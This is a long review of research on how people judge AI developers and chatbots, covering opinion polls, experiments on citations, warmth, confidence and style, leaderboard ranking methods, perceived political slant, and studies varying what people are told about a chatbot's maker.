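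Verasight's respondents were similarly reluctant to say who they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe. While 30% chose the US government and 14% chose Anthropic, the model's developer, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation. This question came closer than most poll questions to asking for a judgment of a particular system. Respondents were more willing to judge AI companies' motives. When asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed, 43% thought the proposals mainly served the companies, 9% thought they mainly protected the public, and 33% were unsure.

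Anthropic's reputation looks very different from one poll to another. In the May poll that Veleonis reported, voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably by an average margin of 20 points, and viewed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI unfavourably by margins of 20 to 42 points. Anthropic placed 15th in the annual Axios Harris ranking of the 100 most visible brands, which Axios (2026) published the same month.

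Part of the explanation may be who does the rating. When a poll asks everyone about a company that half of them have never heard of, some will give their opinion of AI companies in general, while a poll limited to people who know the company gets a smaller and probably more interested group. *Few People Trust AI*, by the reputation consultancy Caliber, describes this pattern. Three-quarters of its respondents had heard of Meta, which had the lowest trust score of the big technology companies. Anthropic and other small AI firms were barely known but did better among those who knew them.

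The Harris rankings also show that opinions can shift quickly. *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (Axios, 2024) reports that the public trusted Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI with AI more than it trusted Meta, ByteDance and X. OpenAI's reputation score that year was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points. The Washington Times (2026) also reports widening gaps for Meta, Nvidia, X and TikTok, but a gap of only 1 point for Anthropic, which was new to the ranking.

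Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that seven of the ten leading AI brands had lost net trust in the United States over the previous year. xAI fell the most, by 5.5 points, while Gemini gained six. These changes are small compared with the differences between companies in the Veleonis poll.

Some polls ask about chief executives, but these are a poor substitute for polls about the companies. unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026) reports an August poll by CNBC and Generation Lab of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34. A majority distrusted each of the nine AI leaders listed to handle AI responsibly, from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Alex Karp of the data-analysis firm Palantir. About 75% distrusted Anthropic's Dario Amodei and about 70% OpenAI's Sam Altman. Voters in the Veleonis poll rated Amodei above Altman, with net ratings of −33 and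 −51. The samples and questions differed, but the order would probably not reverse so easily if most people held firm opinions of the two men.

People can also use and believe a chatbot without thinking well of the industry. In Verasight's sample, 45% agreed that they trusted AI tools to give accurate information, but only 27% thought AI companies did more good than harm (37% thought the two were about equal). For *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), Enock and Margetts asked 2,002 British adults about chatbots without naming any developer. Between 63% and 70% at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of chatbots' information on topics such as health, elections and legal matters.

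### Domestic and foreign developers

American opinion of AI developers is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Morning Consult found that distrust of AI brands was almost entirely limited to rich English-speaking countries, while net trust averaged about +50 in Africa, South America and Asia.

Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, studied whether users in China trust a domestic AI system more than a foreign one. Between February and April 2025, 405 people, most of them students, rated both DeepSeek and ChatGPT on five-point scales. All had recently used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product. The ratings covered cognitive trust, meaning belief that the system is competent and reliable, and affective trust, which is closer to an emotional bond.

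DeepSeek averaged 3.58 for cognitive trust and ChatGPT averaged 3.50, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations, which is very small by the usual conventions. For affective trust, DeepSeek averaged 3.44 and ChatGPT averaged 3.18, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations, which is small to moderate.

These differences could come from the products and access to them rather than from beliefs about the country. DeepSeek may be better at conversation in Chinese, and people in China need a workaround to reach ChatGPT. One item in the affective scale was about whether the system gives empathetic and specific responses, which partly describes the product.

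DeepSeek was rated more favorably relative to ChatGPT by people with high trust in the Chinese government and its AI policies. People with low trust in the government gave the two systems almost the same score on cognitive trust, 3.36 for DeepSeek and 3.38 for ChatGPT, while those with high trust gave DeepSeek 3.81 and ChatGPT 3.62. DeepSeek's lead on affective trust was 0.09 points in the low-trust group and 0.43 in the high-trust group. A difference in quality does not easily explain this pattern, since both groups were rating the same two products. Quality could still explain it if people who trust the government use DeepSeek more and so get better results from it. An experiment that changes only a chatbot's stated nationality can rule this out.

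### Why trust in a company goes with trust in its product

Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues surveyed 11,259 people in twelve countries in 2024. Tampere University's *New study examines trust in artificial intelligence and its developers* reports that trust in AI was closely related to trust in the companies that develop it, but does not give the strength of the relationship. Good experiences with AI and a feeling of connection while using it were associated with trust in every country.

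Trust in a company might lead people to trust its product, but a product that works might equally lead them to trust the company, or a third factor might produce both kinds of trust. Good experience is an obvious candidate for the third factor, and an invented example shows how large its effect could be.

Suppose 200 people have tried a company's chatbot, and half had a good experience. Of the 100 who had a good experience, 80% trust the company and 80% trust the chatbot. Of the 100 who had a bad experience, 20% trust each. Within each group, people who trust the company are no more likely than the others to trust the chatbot. Of the 100 people who trust the company (80 from the first group and 20 from the second), 64 + 4 = 68 trust the chatbot. Of the 100 who do not trust the company, 16 + 16 = 32 trust the chatbot. A pollster would find a gap of 36 percentage points even though neither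 kind of trust influenced the other.

If the pollster compared only people with similar experiences, the gap in this example would disappear. With real data, however, reputation may shape the experience itself. An admirer of the company may persist after a bad answer, or remember it as a minor slip. Adjusting for experience would then remove part of the effect the pollster wanted to measure.

*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) offers some evidence that experience with a tool affects trust in it. Among 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, those who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.85 for the others, but people also use a tool more because they trust it. Perceived expertise and ethical risk were the strongest predictors of trust. ChatGPT's reputation was not a significant predictor, though a sample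 this small could easily miss a moderate effect. Reputation might also have affected trust through perceived expertise, which the analysis counted separately. In interviews, one student said he had stopped trusting ChatGPT with complex tasks after looking up its references and finding that they did not exist.

Zhang and Dafoe found no evidence in 2018 that people who trusted companies with AI were more supportive of developing it. Their analysis was exploratory and measured support for a technology rather than trust in a product. Still, few Americans had used anything like ChatGPT at the time, so the result is consistent with the idea that shared experience later helped connect people's views of AI to their trust in the companies.

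However, experience with AI products cannot explain every developer's reputation. Among Verasight's respondents who had heard of at least one AI tool, 45% had used ChatGPT in the past month, but only 9% had used Claude and 3% DeepSeek. Most Americans with an opinion of Anthropic or DeepSeek probably got it from news, politics or other people. The party gap over OpenAI has also grown, even though Republicans and Democrats can use the same ChatGPT. Unless their experiences with it diverged sharply after 2024, something other than the product moved their opinions of the company apart.

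## Experiments on how people judge AI from its answers alone

To learn how people judge a chatbot's answers, and how much they can learn from the answers alone, researchers hide the developer's name or keep it the same for everyone. They do this because what people hear about a system can affect their judgments more than what it does. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, found that users' ratings of a model reflect their expectations more than its performance.

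### Citations

A link to a source helps readers who follow it and may also reassure readers who don't. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities with 303 people. Each participant typed in ten questions of their own, read ChatGPT's answers (cut to at most three sentences) and rated their trust in each from 1 to 10.

The researchers randomly assigned people to see answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some of the people shown citations got links to web pages relevant to the answer, while others got links from earlier participants' questions. Each citation was a number in brackets, and its web address appeared only when someone moved the mouse over it.

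Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase from none to one was clear, but the difference between one and five could be chance. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and irrelevant ones by about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the standard errors are about 0.09, so an increase of 0.13 could easily be chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the analysis treats some 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave about ten.

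Participants moved the mouse over a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or about 10%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 hovered over at least one. These figures overstate how much people checked, since a web address alone rarely shows whether the page supports the answer. People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, which could be because checking reduced their trust or because they checked answers they already doubted.

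Participants could tell that a citation was irrelevant only by moving the mouse over it, which they seldom did. Those who checked an irrelevant link did not trust later answers any less. Most of the gap in trust between relevant and irrelevant citations therefore probably has some cause other than participants noticing the irrelevance, such as chance differences between the two groups.

Ding and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were correct. Their software searched for links after ChatGPT had written the answer and showed them to randomly chosen participants, so a citation was no evidence that an answer was accurate. A citation is better evidence when a system takes its answer from the cited page, but readers cannot tell whether it did without opening the page.

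### Warmth and the decision to check

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested the effect of a friendly tone by changing the tone of chatbot answers but not the facts. They used GPT-4.1 to write neutral answers and then to rewrite them with emojis, emotional words, the opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. They randomly assigned each of 199 participants to the friendly or the neutral version.

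Participants answered six multiple-choice questions and saw a chatbot's answer to each, three correct and three incorrect. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito. Participants could ask the chatbot further questions, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. They earned a small reward for accuracy, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

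Some people still accepted wrong answers, and others rejected correct ones. People who used the warm chatbot agreed with it when it was wrong more often than those who used the neutral one, even though both gave the same information. The chatbot's warmth came from emojis and stock phrases, which didn't indicate whether an answer was right, whereas people in McKee and colleagues' game inferred warmth from a description of their partner's actual incentives.

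Whether people checked an answer depended more on the person than on the answer. Some checked every time, often because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for a chatbot, while others never saw a reason to check. People who trusted chatbots more were less inclined to check. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude people had before the task, but they measured it afterward, so catching the chatbot in a mistake may have lowered it.

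Participants who checked answers with other AI tools tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. This is probably largely because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict, and took the wrong options from common misleading search results. Web search should be more useful for checking something like a museum's opening hours. People may also check less in everyday life than they did in this study, where the page had a search button and participants knew that software was recording their visits.

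Participants also found the neutral chatbot fairly warm (4.78, against 5.66 for the warm version), so the study compared a warm chatbot with a slightly less warm one. Earlier results on warmth are mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite one experiment in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot, and another in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

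### Confidence

Language models can produce false statements that sound plausible, so a confident tone is not a reliable sign that an answer is correct. Readers may still take a fluent explanation as a sign of knowledge. In research that Yazan and colleagues review, people who mainly used chatbots were more confident in their conclusions even when their accuracy was low. Several said they found a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

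In a 2024 experiment from the same review, Kim and colleagues varied how an AI system expressed uncertainty when answering medical questions. Participants with access to the AI checked other sources less than those without it, and gave less accurate answers. Searching the web made participants with the AI less likely to agree with it blindly and improved their accuracy, but they still did worse than those without it.

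A convincing wrong explanation can do harm that doesn't show up in average accuracy. Another experiment in the review compared people who checked claims using ChatGPT with people who checked them using Wikipedia passages. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the ChatGPT group was faster. But when ChatGPT was wrong, its explanations made people less accurate.

An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose people get 70% of claims right with Wikipedia. With a chatbot, they get 80% right when it is correct and 40% right when it is wrong. If the chatbot is correct three-quarters of the time, their overall accuracy is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. This average is the same as with Wikipedia, so it doesn't show that accuracy drops from 70% to 40% when the chatbot is wrong.

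### Style and what people would pay for it

In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) asked 117 American participants who had used AI before to bid money as well as give ratings, because ratings cost nothing to give. They compared texts from Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.1, which were labelled only "Model A" to "Model D". Each model had explained an economic concept to a beginner, drafted an email to a manager and given advice on choosing a holiday.

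After rating the texts, participants chose a model and bid up to $15 for access to it. Under the rules they read, a computer would draw a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much would buy access at that price, and everyone else would pay nothing. This gives people a reason to bid what they think access is worth. Someone who values it at $6 could end up paying $8 if they bid $9, or miss the chance to buy at $5 if they bid $4. However, Karim did not carry out the purchases, and accepts that this makes the bids closer to answers to a hypothetical question.

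The average bid was $6.70. Bids were $0.52 higher for each additional point a text received for prose and originality on a seven-point scale, with a standard error of $0.65. The 95% interval runs from about −$0.76 to $1.79, so buyers may value style a fair amount or not at all. This is weak evidence for Karim's conclusion that people see good style as a baseline and will not pay extra for it.

Participants' preferences about length may have depended on their instructions. A high rating for conciseness best predicted the choices of those told to pick the most beautiful model. For those choosing a model for their own use, the best predictor was a high rating for originality, though that association was not statistically significant. These results do not support a simple rule that people prefer longer answers. Participants rated how concise the texts seemed, which is not the same as word count.

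The ratings for clarity, tone, prose, conciseness and originality tended to rise and fall together. A single factor accounted for 63.2% of the variation; it would have accounted for about 20% if the five ratings had been unrelated. Karim calls this a halo effect, but clear texts may also be better written in other ways. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could edit a text to make it less elegant but equally clear, then see whether its clarity ratings fell.

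Karim also found that people who chose ChatGPT bid more when they rated its style highly, and calls this a "brand premium". The brand cannot have caused this, since participants did not know which model was ChatGPT. Only about 20 people chose it, and Karim ran the same test on all four models, which makes a chance result more likely. Participants chose Gemini most often (35%, against 17% for ChatGPT), although slightly more people in Verasight's poll were familiar with ChatGPT (90%) than with Gemini (83%).

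### How anonymous votes become a ranking

LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, collects similar judgements on a much larger scale. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models and votes for the better one. In its first year, the site gathered more than two million votes on over 150 models.

Most pairs of models meet too rarely for a simple count of wins to be fair, since a model that happens to face weak opponents will win more. The Bradley-Terry model solves this by giving every AI model a strength and assuming that

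chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, A's strength is 1.5 times B's. If B also wins 60% against C, A's strength is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times C's. A should then win 2.25/3.25, or 69%, of votes against C, even if no one has compared the two directly.

Chatbot Arena borrowed the Elo system from chess. Elo uses the same idea as the Bradley-Terry model but can update the scores after every vote, which makes the result depend on the order of the votes. Suppose two models start with 1,000 points each and each wins one vote. With a common setting, the winner of the first vote rises to 1,016 and the loser falls to 984. When the loser wins the second vote, it gains 17.5 points because its win was less expected, and it finishes ahead by 1,001.5 to 998.5. If the votes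 had come in the opposite order, the other model would have finished ahead. *Ranking Unraveled*, by Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, lists inconsistent Elo rankings among the problems of comparing AI systems this way. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once removes the effect of their order.

Neither method can tell why a visitor preferred an answer. A voter may choose the correct one, or the one with more headings and bullet points. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a rival leaderboard, adjusts the Bradley-Terry scores to reduce the influence of superficial presentation. One way to do this is to add a term for style:

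log-odds that A beats B = (score of A − score of B) + s × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)

Here the scores are the logarithms of the strengths, and s measures how much voters favour longer answers. Similar terms can account for headings, lists and bold text.

Suppose AI systems A and B are equally good, but the longer answer wins 60% of the time. If A gives the longer answer in 800 of 1,000 votes, it wins 480 of those and 80 of the other 200, or 56% overall. A would therefore rank ahead of B unless the ranking is adjusted for length, which would make them level. But an answer may be longer because it includes a warning that the reader needs, and then the adjustment removes a real advantage. The votes don't record whether either answer was correct, so we can't tell from them whether the adjustment is removing a bias or a real advantage.

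*HUMAINE* used a similar anonymous comparison but asked about several qualities separately. Prolific, the research recruitment company that published it, collected conversations with 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Participants called a tie in 10% of comparisons when asked for an overall winner, but in 65% when asked about trust and safety. The models may have been equally safe in these conversations, or the conversations may have given people no way to tell.

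Prolific weighted the results to match the two countries' populations. A site with self-selected visitors cannot achieve this simply by collecting more votes. Prolific found that preferences differed most by age and that a model's rank could shift substantially between age groups. A single ranking hides these differences, so adults' votes could mislead a school choosing a chatbot for teenagers.

### Ratings of political slant

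In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied how Americans see the politics of AI systems. They put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies, then asked 10,007 people to compare the answers and judge which way they leaned, collecting 180,126 evaluations. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the raters saw "anonymized results", so company names did not influence them.

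According to Stanford, raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats did in models from seven. Raters perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. The average ratings for Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. xAI's models had the second-strongest perceived slant, although the company promotes its commitment to unbiased answers and Musk often attacks "woke" AI.

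In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round of ratings, from late summer 2025, in which raters judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. Anyone who guessed Grok's politics from Musk's would have wrongly predicted these ratings. The study cannot show whether the raters would have judged the same answers differently under Musk's name.

The more recent *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different picture of Grok. In this study, 7,434 Americans each stated their position on four political issues and rated one AI answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The answers covered 20 issues, and many were replies to politically charged questions from the discussion site Reddit. The table shows average approval from people on each side, from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).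 The last three rows give the results when the researchers told GPT 5.4 how to answer.

| | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, told to present both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
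| GPT 5.4, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Grok's answers were about equally popular with liberals and conservatives, mainly because liberals liked them less than the other models' answers. They leaned towards liberals on abortion and towards conservatives on deportation. xAI may have changed the model since 2025, but the two studies also used different questions and measured different things, since an answer can seem neutral and still please one side more. Either way, someone who relied on the 2025 ratings to judge Grok in 2026 could easily have been misled.

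Scores varied more between different instructions to GPT than between different companies' models with default instructions. Conservative approval ranged from 0.47 to 0.74 across the three sets of instructions to GPT, but only from 0.59 to 0.64 across the five models' default answers. Since businesses that build on a model can write their own instructions, the developer's name may be a poor guide to a particular chatbot's politics. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall similarly found that telling models to be neutral reduced the slant people perceived.

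Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. But people may call an answer unslanted because they like it. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding in advance which side an answer would argue. They found that people on each side gave the highest approval to answers that took their own side, and that their approval of balanced answers was lower by an average of about 0.06.

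On average, agreement that an answer was fair was at most 2% lower for balanced answers than for answers that argued only the participant's own side. Participants' ratings of approval, fairness and bias were also strongly correlated, as one would expect if agreeing with an answer shaped all three. When non-experts call a chatbot "fair", their judgment may therefore largely reflect whether it agrees with them. One participant who rated a balanced answer on school vouchers objected to the idea that the question had two sides.

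### Lay people and experts

There is a case for letting ordinary people judge whether an AI's answers are politically slanted. Hall argues that contested questions of value have no objectively unbiased answer, and that public trust depends on how people perceive the answers. He also accepts that an answer can be factually correct and still seem slanted. Medical advice is different, because a wrong dose is unsafe even if the patient approves of the advice.

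Hall also co-wrote *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Forum AI, a company that builds AI evaluations around expert judgement. The paper argues that a novice reading an answer about a medical condition might focus on its tone or length, while a clinician would check whether it identifies an emergency, separates established treatments from disputed ones and is only as confident as the evidence allows. This is plausible and fits the experiments on warmth and confidence, but the paper bases the argument on general research on expertise, and Forum AI has an interest in the conclusion. Testing it would require lay people and clinicians to rate the same answers, some of them friendly but wrong.

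Experts do not always agree either. Forum AI had two experts apply the same written standards to AI-generated news answers and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.69 and 0.83 on source quality, and 0.72 on neutrality. Goldfarb and colleagues also cite research showing that expert judgement is most reliable in fields where people get regular feedback on their mistakes, and tends to fail in long-range political forecasting. People who judge whether an AI system has a hidden fault may get very little feedback, whatever their training.

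In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who said they were more familiar with AI and chatbots did better when the chatbot's answer was wrong. This is a limited comparison of people with more and less knowledge, because they were familiar with the technology, not the geography or biology in the questions. They also rated their own familiarity, so the result may partly reflect other differences between people who feel comfortable with chatbots and people who do not.

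## Experiments that change what people are told about the developer

Researchers can give everyone the same AI system and randomly vary what each person is told about its maker, so any reliable difference in people's judgements must come from the description. The survey by Huang and colleagues could not rule out differences between the products themselves as an explanation. They did ask people whether they had trusted DeepSeek before using it, but people may not remember this accurately after months of use.

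Few experiments of this kind deal with AI developers, and at first sight their results disagree.

### The same chatbot as American and as Chinese

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot in April 2026. Participants first read a short description of a new model. Some read that it was DiscoveryAI, developed by an American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, developed by a Chinese company. The descriptions otherwise matched, and both praised the model as "state-of-the-art" and a result of national innovation. In fact, everyone talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

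After reading the description, participants rated their trust in the model on seven-point scales. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with it about one of two claims: that some government surveillance is necessary for national security, or that social media makes people stupid. The model had instructions to argue against whatever the participant believed. Participants rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100 before and after the debate, then rated how objective the model had been.

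The model was persuasive under both labels. On a scale where higher numbers are closer to the model's side, participants' average position moved from 25.4 to 35.8. Liu and colleagues had predicted a smaller shift under the Chinese label, but the difference between the labels was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). They also found no detectable difference in how much participants trusted the model's skill or how objective they thought it had been.

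The Chinese label did lower trust in the model's intentions, which includes trust that it cares about users' well-being. The difference from the American label was 0.26 standard deviations (p = 0.009, 95% interval about 0.06 to 0.46). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the American label would report more trust than a random person who saw the Chinese one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

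Participants gave these ratings before exchanging any messages with the model, and the researchers did not repeat the questions afterwards. The distrust may have faded during the three rounds of polite argument, or people may have changed their minds despite it.

The transcripts show little sign that participants resisted the model more when it was labeled Chinese. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.5, which was not shown the labels, code all 1,209 participant messages. Participants made roughly three times as many concessions in later rounds as in the first, at similar rates under both labels. Only ten messages disparaged the model or its origin, four sent to the "American" model and six to the "Chinese" one. Participants made slightly fewer counterarguments against the "Chinese" model, the opposite of what the researchers expected, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction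 for the number of tests. GPT-5.5's estimates of how much participants changed their views correlated only modestly with participants' own reports, so the transcripts are supporting evidence at best.

Liu and colleagues also expected the Chinese label to matter most to people high in collective narcissism, a defensive belief in their nation's greatness that makes them quick to see insults to it. These people changed their minds less than others did, but the difference was the same under either label.

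The researchers excluded 40 people who could not recall the model's name or country, so the results describe people who noticed the label, which many users of a real product might not. That left 181 people with the American label and 222 with the Chinese one. If each label was equally likely, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about one time in twenty, so the memory test may have removed more people from the American group. This could slightly distort the comparison if people who failed the test also differ in how much they trust AI.

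### What the equivalence test and the Bayes factor show

A non-significant difference can mean that the label has no effect or that the study had too few participants to detect one. Liu and colleagues used two methods to tell these apart.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than the smallest one that would matter. The researchers set this limit at 0.28 standard deviations, the smallest effect their study could reliably detect. They tested whether the true difference was above −0.28 and whether it was below +0.28. Passing both tests at the 5% level means that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits. For attitude change, the larger of the two p-values was 0.037, so the result passed. Their published statistics imply an observed difference of about 0.10, with an interval that reaches 0.27 on one side, just inside the limit.

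The limit is wide. Attitudes moved by 10.4 points on average, and the standard deviation of these changes was about 17.6 points, so the limit of 0.28 standard deviations is about 4.9 points. The label could have cut the model's persuasive effect by almost half and still have counted as making no difference. With a stricter limit of 0.20, self-reported attitude change fails the test, but GPT-5.5's measure of movement in the transcripts still passes. At 0.28, trust in the model's skill passed easily and perceived objectivity narrowly failed (p = 0.063).

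The Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio like those in the worked example about firms A and B. For attitude change it was 12, so the data were 12 times as probable if the label makes no difference as if it does. Someone who started with even odds would end up 12/13, or about 92%, confident that the label makes no difference.

However, "some difference" has to be spelled out as a range of possible sizes before anyone can calculate how probable the data are. Liu and colleagues used an approximation that for a simple comparison is roughly

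Bayes factor for no difference ≈ √n × e^(−t²/2)

where n is the number of people and t is the observed difference divided by its standard error. Here t² is 1.07, which gives 20.1 × 0.59 = 11.8, close to the published value. Even an observed difference of exactly zero would give only √403, or about 20.

This approximation treats very large effects as quite possible, so a small observed difference counts heavily against "some difference". If we instead expect label effects to be modest, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same data give a Bayes factor of only about 1.5, which is very weak evidence against a difference. The Bayes factor of 12 is therefore a good reason to doubt that the label has a large effect on persuasion, but a poor reason to rule out a small one.

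### A warning that the chatbot favours the other party

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) varied what people read about ChatGPT's politics but always used its real name. Between December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic belief with ChatGPT. All held at least one view that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

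Before the conversation, a control group saw only a waiting screen. Another group read that AI systems can have biases and that companies try to reduce them. The remaining participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, so Republicans read about a "liberal skew" and Democrats about a right-wing one. For half of them, the researchers used firmer wording and added a photograph and facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 towards Joe Biden's re-election. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had criticised the Democratic Party.

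On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 points after the plain partisan warning, and 0.86 points after the version with Altman. The two warnings cut persuasion by 23% (95% interval 9% to 35%) and 28% (16% to 40%), respectively. In the control group, 34.4% of people dropped the belief entirely or switched to the economists' view, compared with 22.1% after the warning with Altman. The general notice about AI bias had no detectable effect.

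These results do not show that Altman's politics made any difference. The two partisan warnings differed in effect by 0.07 points, and the margin of error for comparing two groups was about 0.17. Even a clear gap would have been hard to interpret, because the warning that mentioned Altman was also worded more firmly. Republicans who got the plain warning read that the skew "may cause" biased answers and that such systems are designed to be neutral. Those who got the stronger version read that the skew "causes" biased answers, without the reassurance about neutrality. To isolate Altman's effect, a researcher would have to add the material about him without changing anything else.

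The warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive, although they told Democrats that its training data leaned right and Republicans that it leaned left. The data cannot lean both ways overall, so at least one party received a misleading warning. Persuasion fell somewhat more among Democrats, though this difference could easily be chance. Yet their warning conflicted with Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's blind study, in which raters had judged OpenAI's models to lean left.

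DiGiuseppe and Robison expected that people might resist by paying less attention, dismissing the arguments or arguing back. They had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and pick the person who argued more, then turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry method. After the stronger warning, more people kept a belief that economists reject. People also wrote more and argued more, but were not clearly more dismissive. The researchers interpret this as partisans defending their side. It could also be sensible scrutiny of a source suspected of bias, which would look much the same in a transcript.

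The stronger warning also lowered ratings of how persuasive ChatGPT had been by 0.31 standard deviations, and people's willingness to use it again to challenge their views by 0.20. Trust in AI chatbots to give reliable information fell by 0.10, so an accusation against one product seems to have slightly reduced trust in chatbots in general.

### Facts about a company without its product

Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, studied what gives an AI company a good reputation. In February 2024, 600 people in Singapore graded imaginary companies from short descriptions, without seeing any product. Each description had five statements, covering transparency, benevolence, standards, training data and reliability. Each statement came in three versions, which made 243 possible companies. Every participant graded 40 of them, and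 the researchers discarded each person's first 13 grades as practice, leaving 16,200.

The table shows how much each version raised the average grade compared with the version in the second column.

| | Starting point | Middle version | Top version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Gives no explanations of how its AI works | Selective explanations: +0.87 | Full explanations: +1.82 |
| Benevolence | Sees no benefits for society, ignores customers' feedback | Sees benefits, ignores feedback: +0.69 | Sees benefits, uses feedback: +1.52 |
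| Standards | Follows its own | Follows national ones: +0.47 | Follows international ones: +0.62 |
| Training data | A little public data | A lot of public data: +0.43 | A little data designed for the task: +0.02 |
| Reliability | Works in standard environments | Also in certain complex ones: +0.12 | Also in a variety of complex ones: +0.14 |

A company at the starting point on all five attributes had a predicted grade of 2.87. Full explanations raised the predicted grade 13 times as much as the highest level of reliability did. Prissé and colleagues suggest that people assume the technology will work well enough for their own ordinary needs.

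The wording could also explain these results. Even the least reliable company was described as making technology that does its job in standard environments, so nobody read about a product that fails. By contrast, a company that explains nothing and ignores its customers sounds plainly bad. The size of each effect depends on how different the researchers made the versions, and a statement such as "gives a wrong answer one time in ten" might have changed grades more than anything in the table. Participants may also have misread the top version of the data statement, because "data it has designed" could sound as if the company had invented its data. Prissé and colleagues conclude instead that people do not understand data quality.

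Reading that a company explains how its AI works was enough to affect participants' judgments, even though they never saw an explanation. The descriptions presented everything as fact, whereas people usually learn about a company's openness from the company, which has an interest in claiming it. The experiment did not test whether people would discount such a claim. Grading 40 companies in a row also makes the differences between them obvious, but someone who looks at a single product may never notice that its maker has explained nothing.

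### Trust in skill and trust in intentions

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, which validates a trust questionnaire, varies an AI assistant's performance and integrity separately. Participants imagine that the assistant once helped them choose a phone plan. In the low-performance version, the plan had poor reception and too little data. In the low-integrity version, the assistant put companies that paid for placement at the top of its list, and the best plans were on the second page. Both versions describe poor service, but only the second gives participants a reason to suspect that the assistant favored those companies over them.

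In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the nationality label affected trust in intentions but left trust in skill almost unchanged. This partly fits research on national stereotypes, which suggested that people might see a developer from a powerful rival country as capable but ill-intentioned. However, the experiment described both models as state-of-the-art, which may have evened out the skill ratings. The intention ratings also measured more than intentions, because they combined benevolence with integrity, and the questionnaire's designers grouped reliability with integrity.

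Trusting a foreign developer's intentions less can be reasonable rather than biased, because a company's location affects which government can demand its users' data and which courts can help them. In Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, some interviewees in China felt safer with Chinese tools because they believed their data would stay in the country. An office worker in Shanghai preferred the Chinese chatbot Doubao partly because she expected that, as a citizen, she could seek protection if something went wrong. These are reasons to trust a domestic company with personal data, but not to expect more accurate medical advice from its chatbot.

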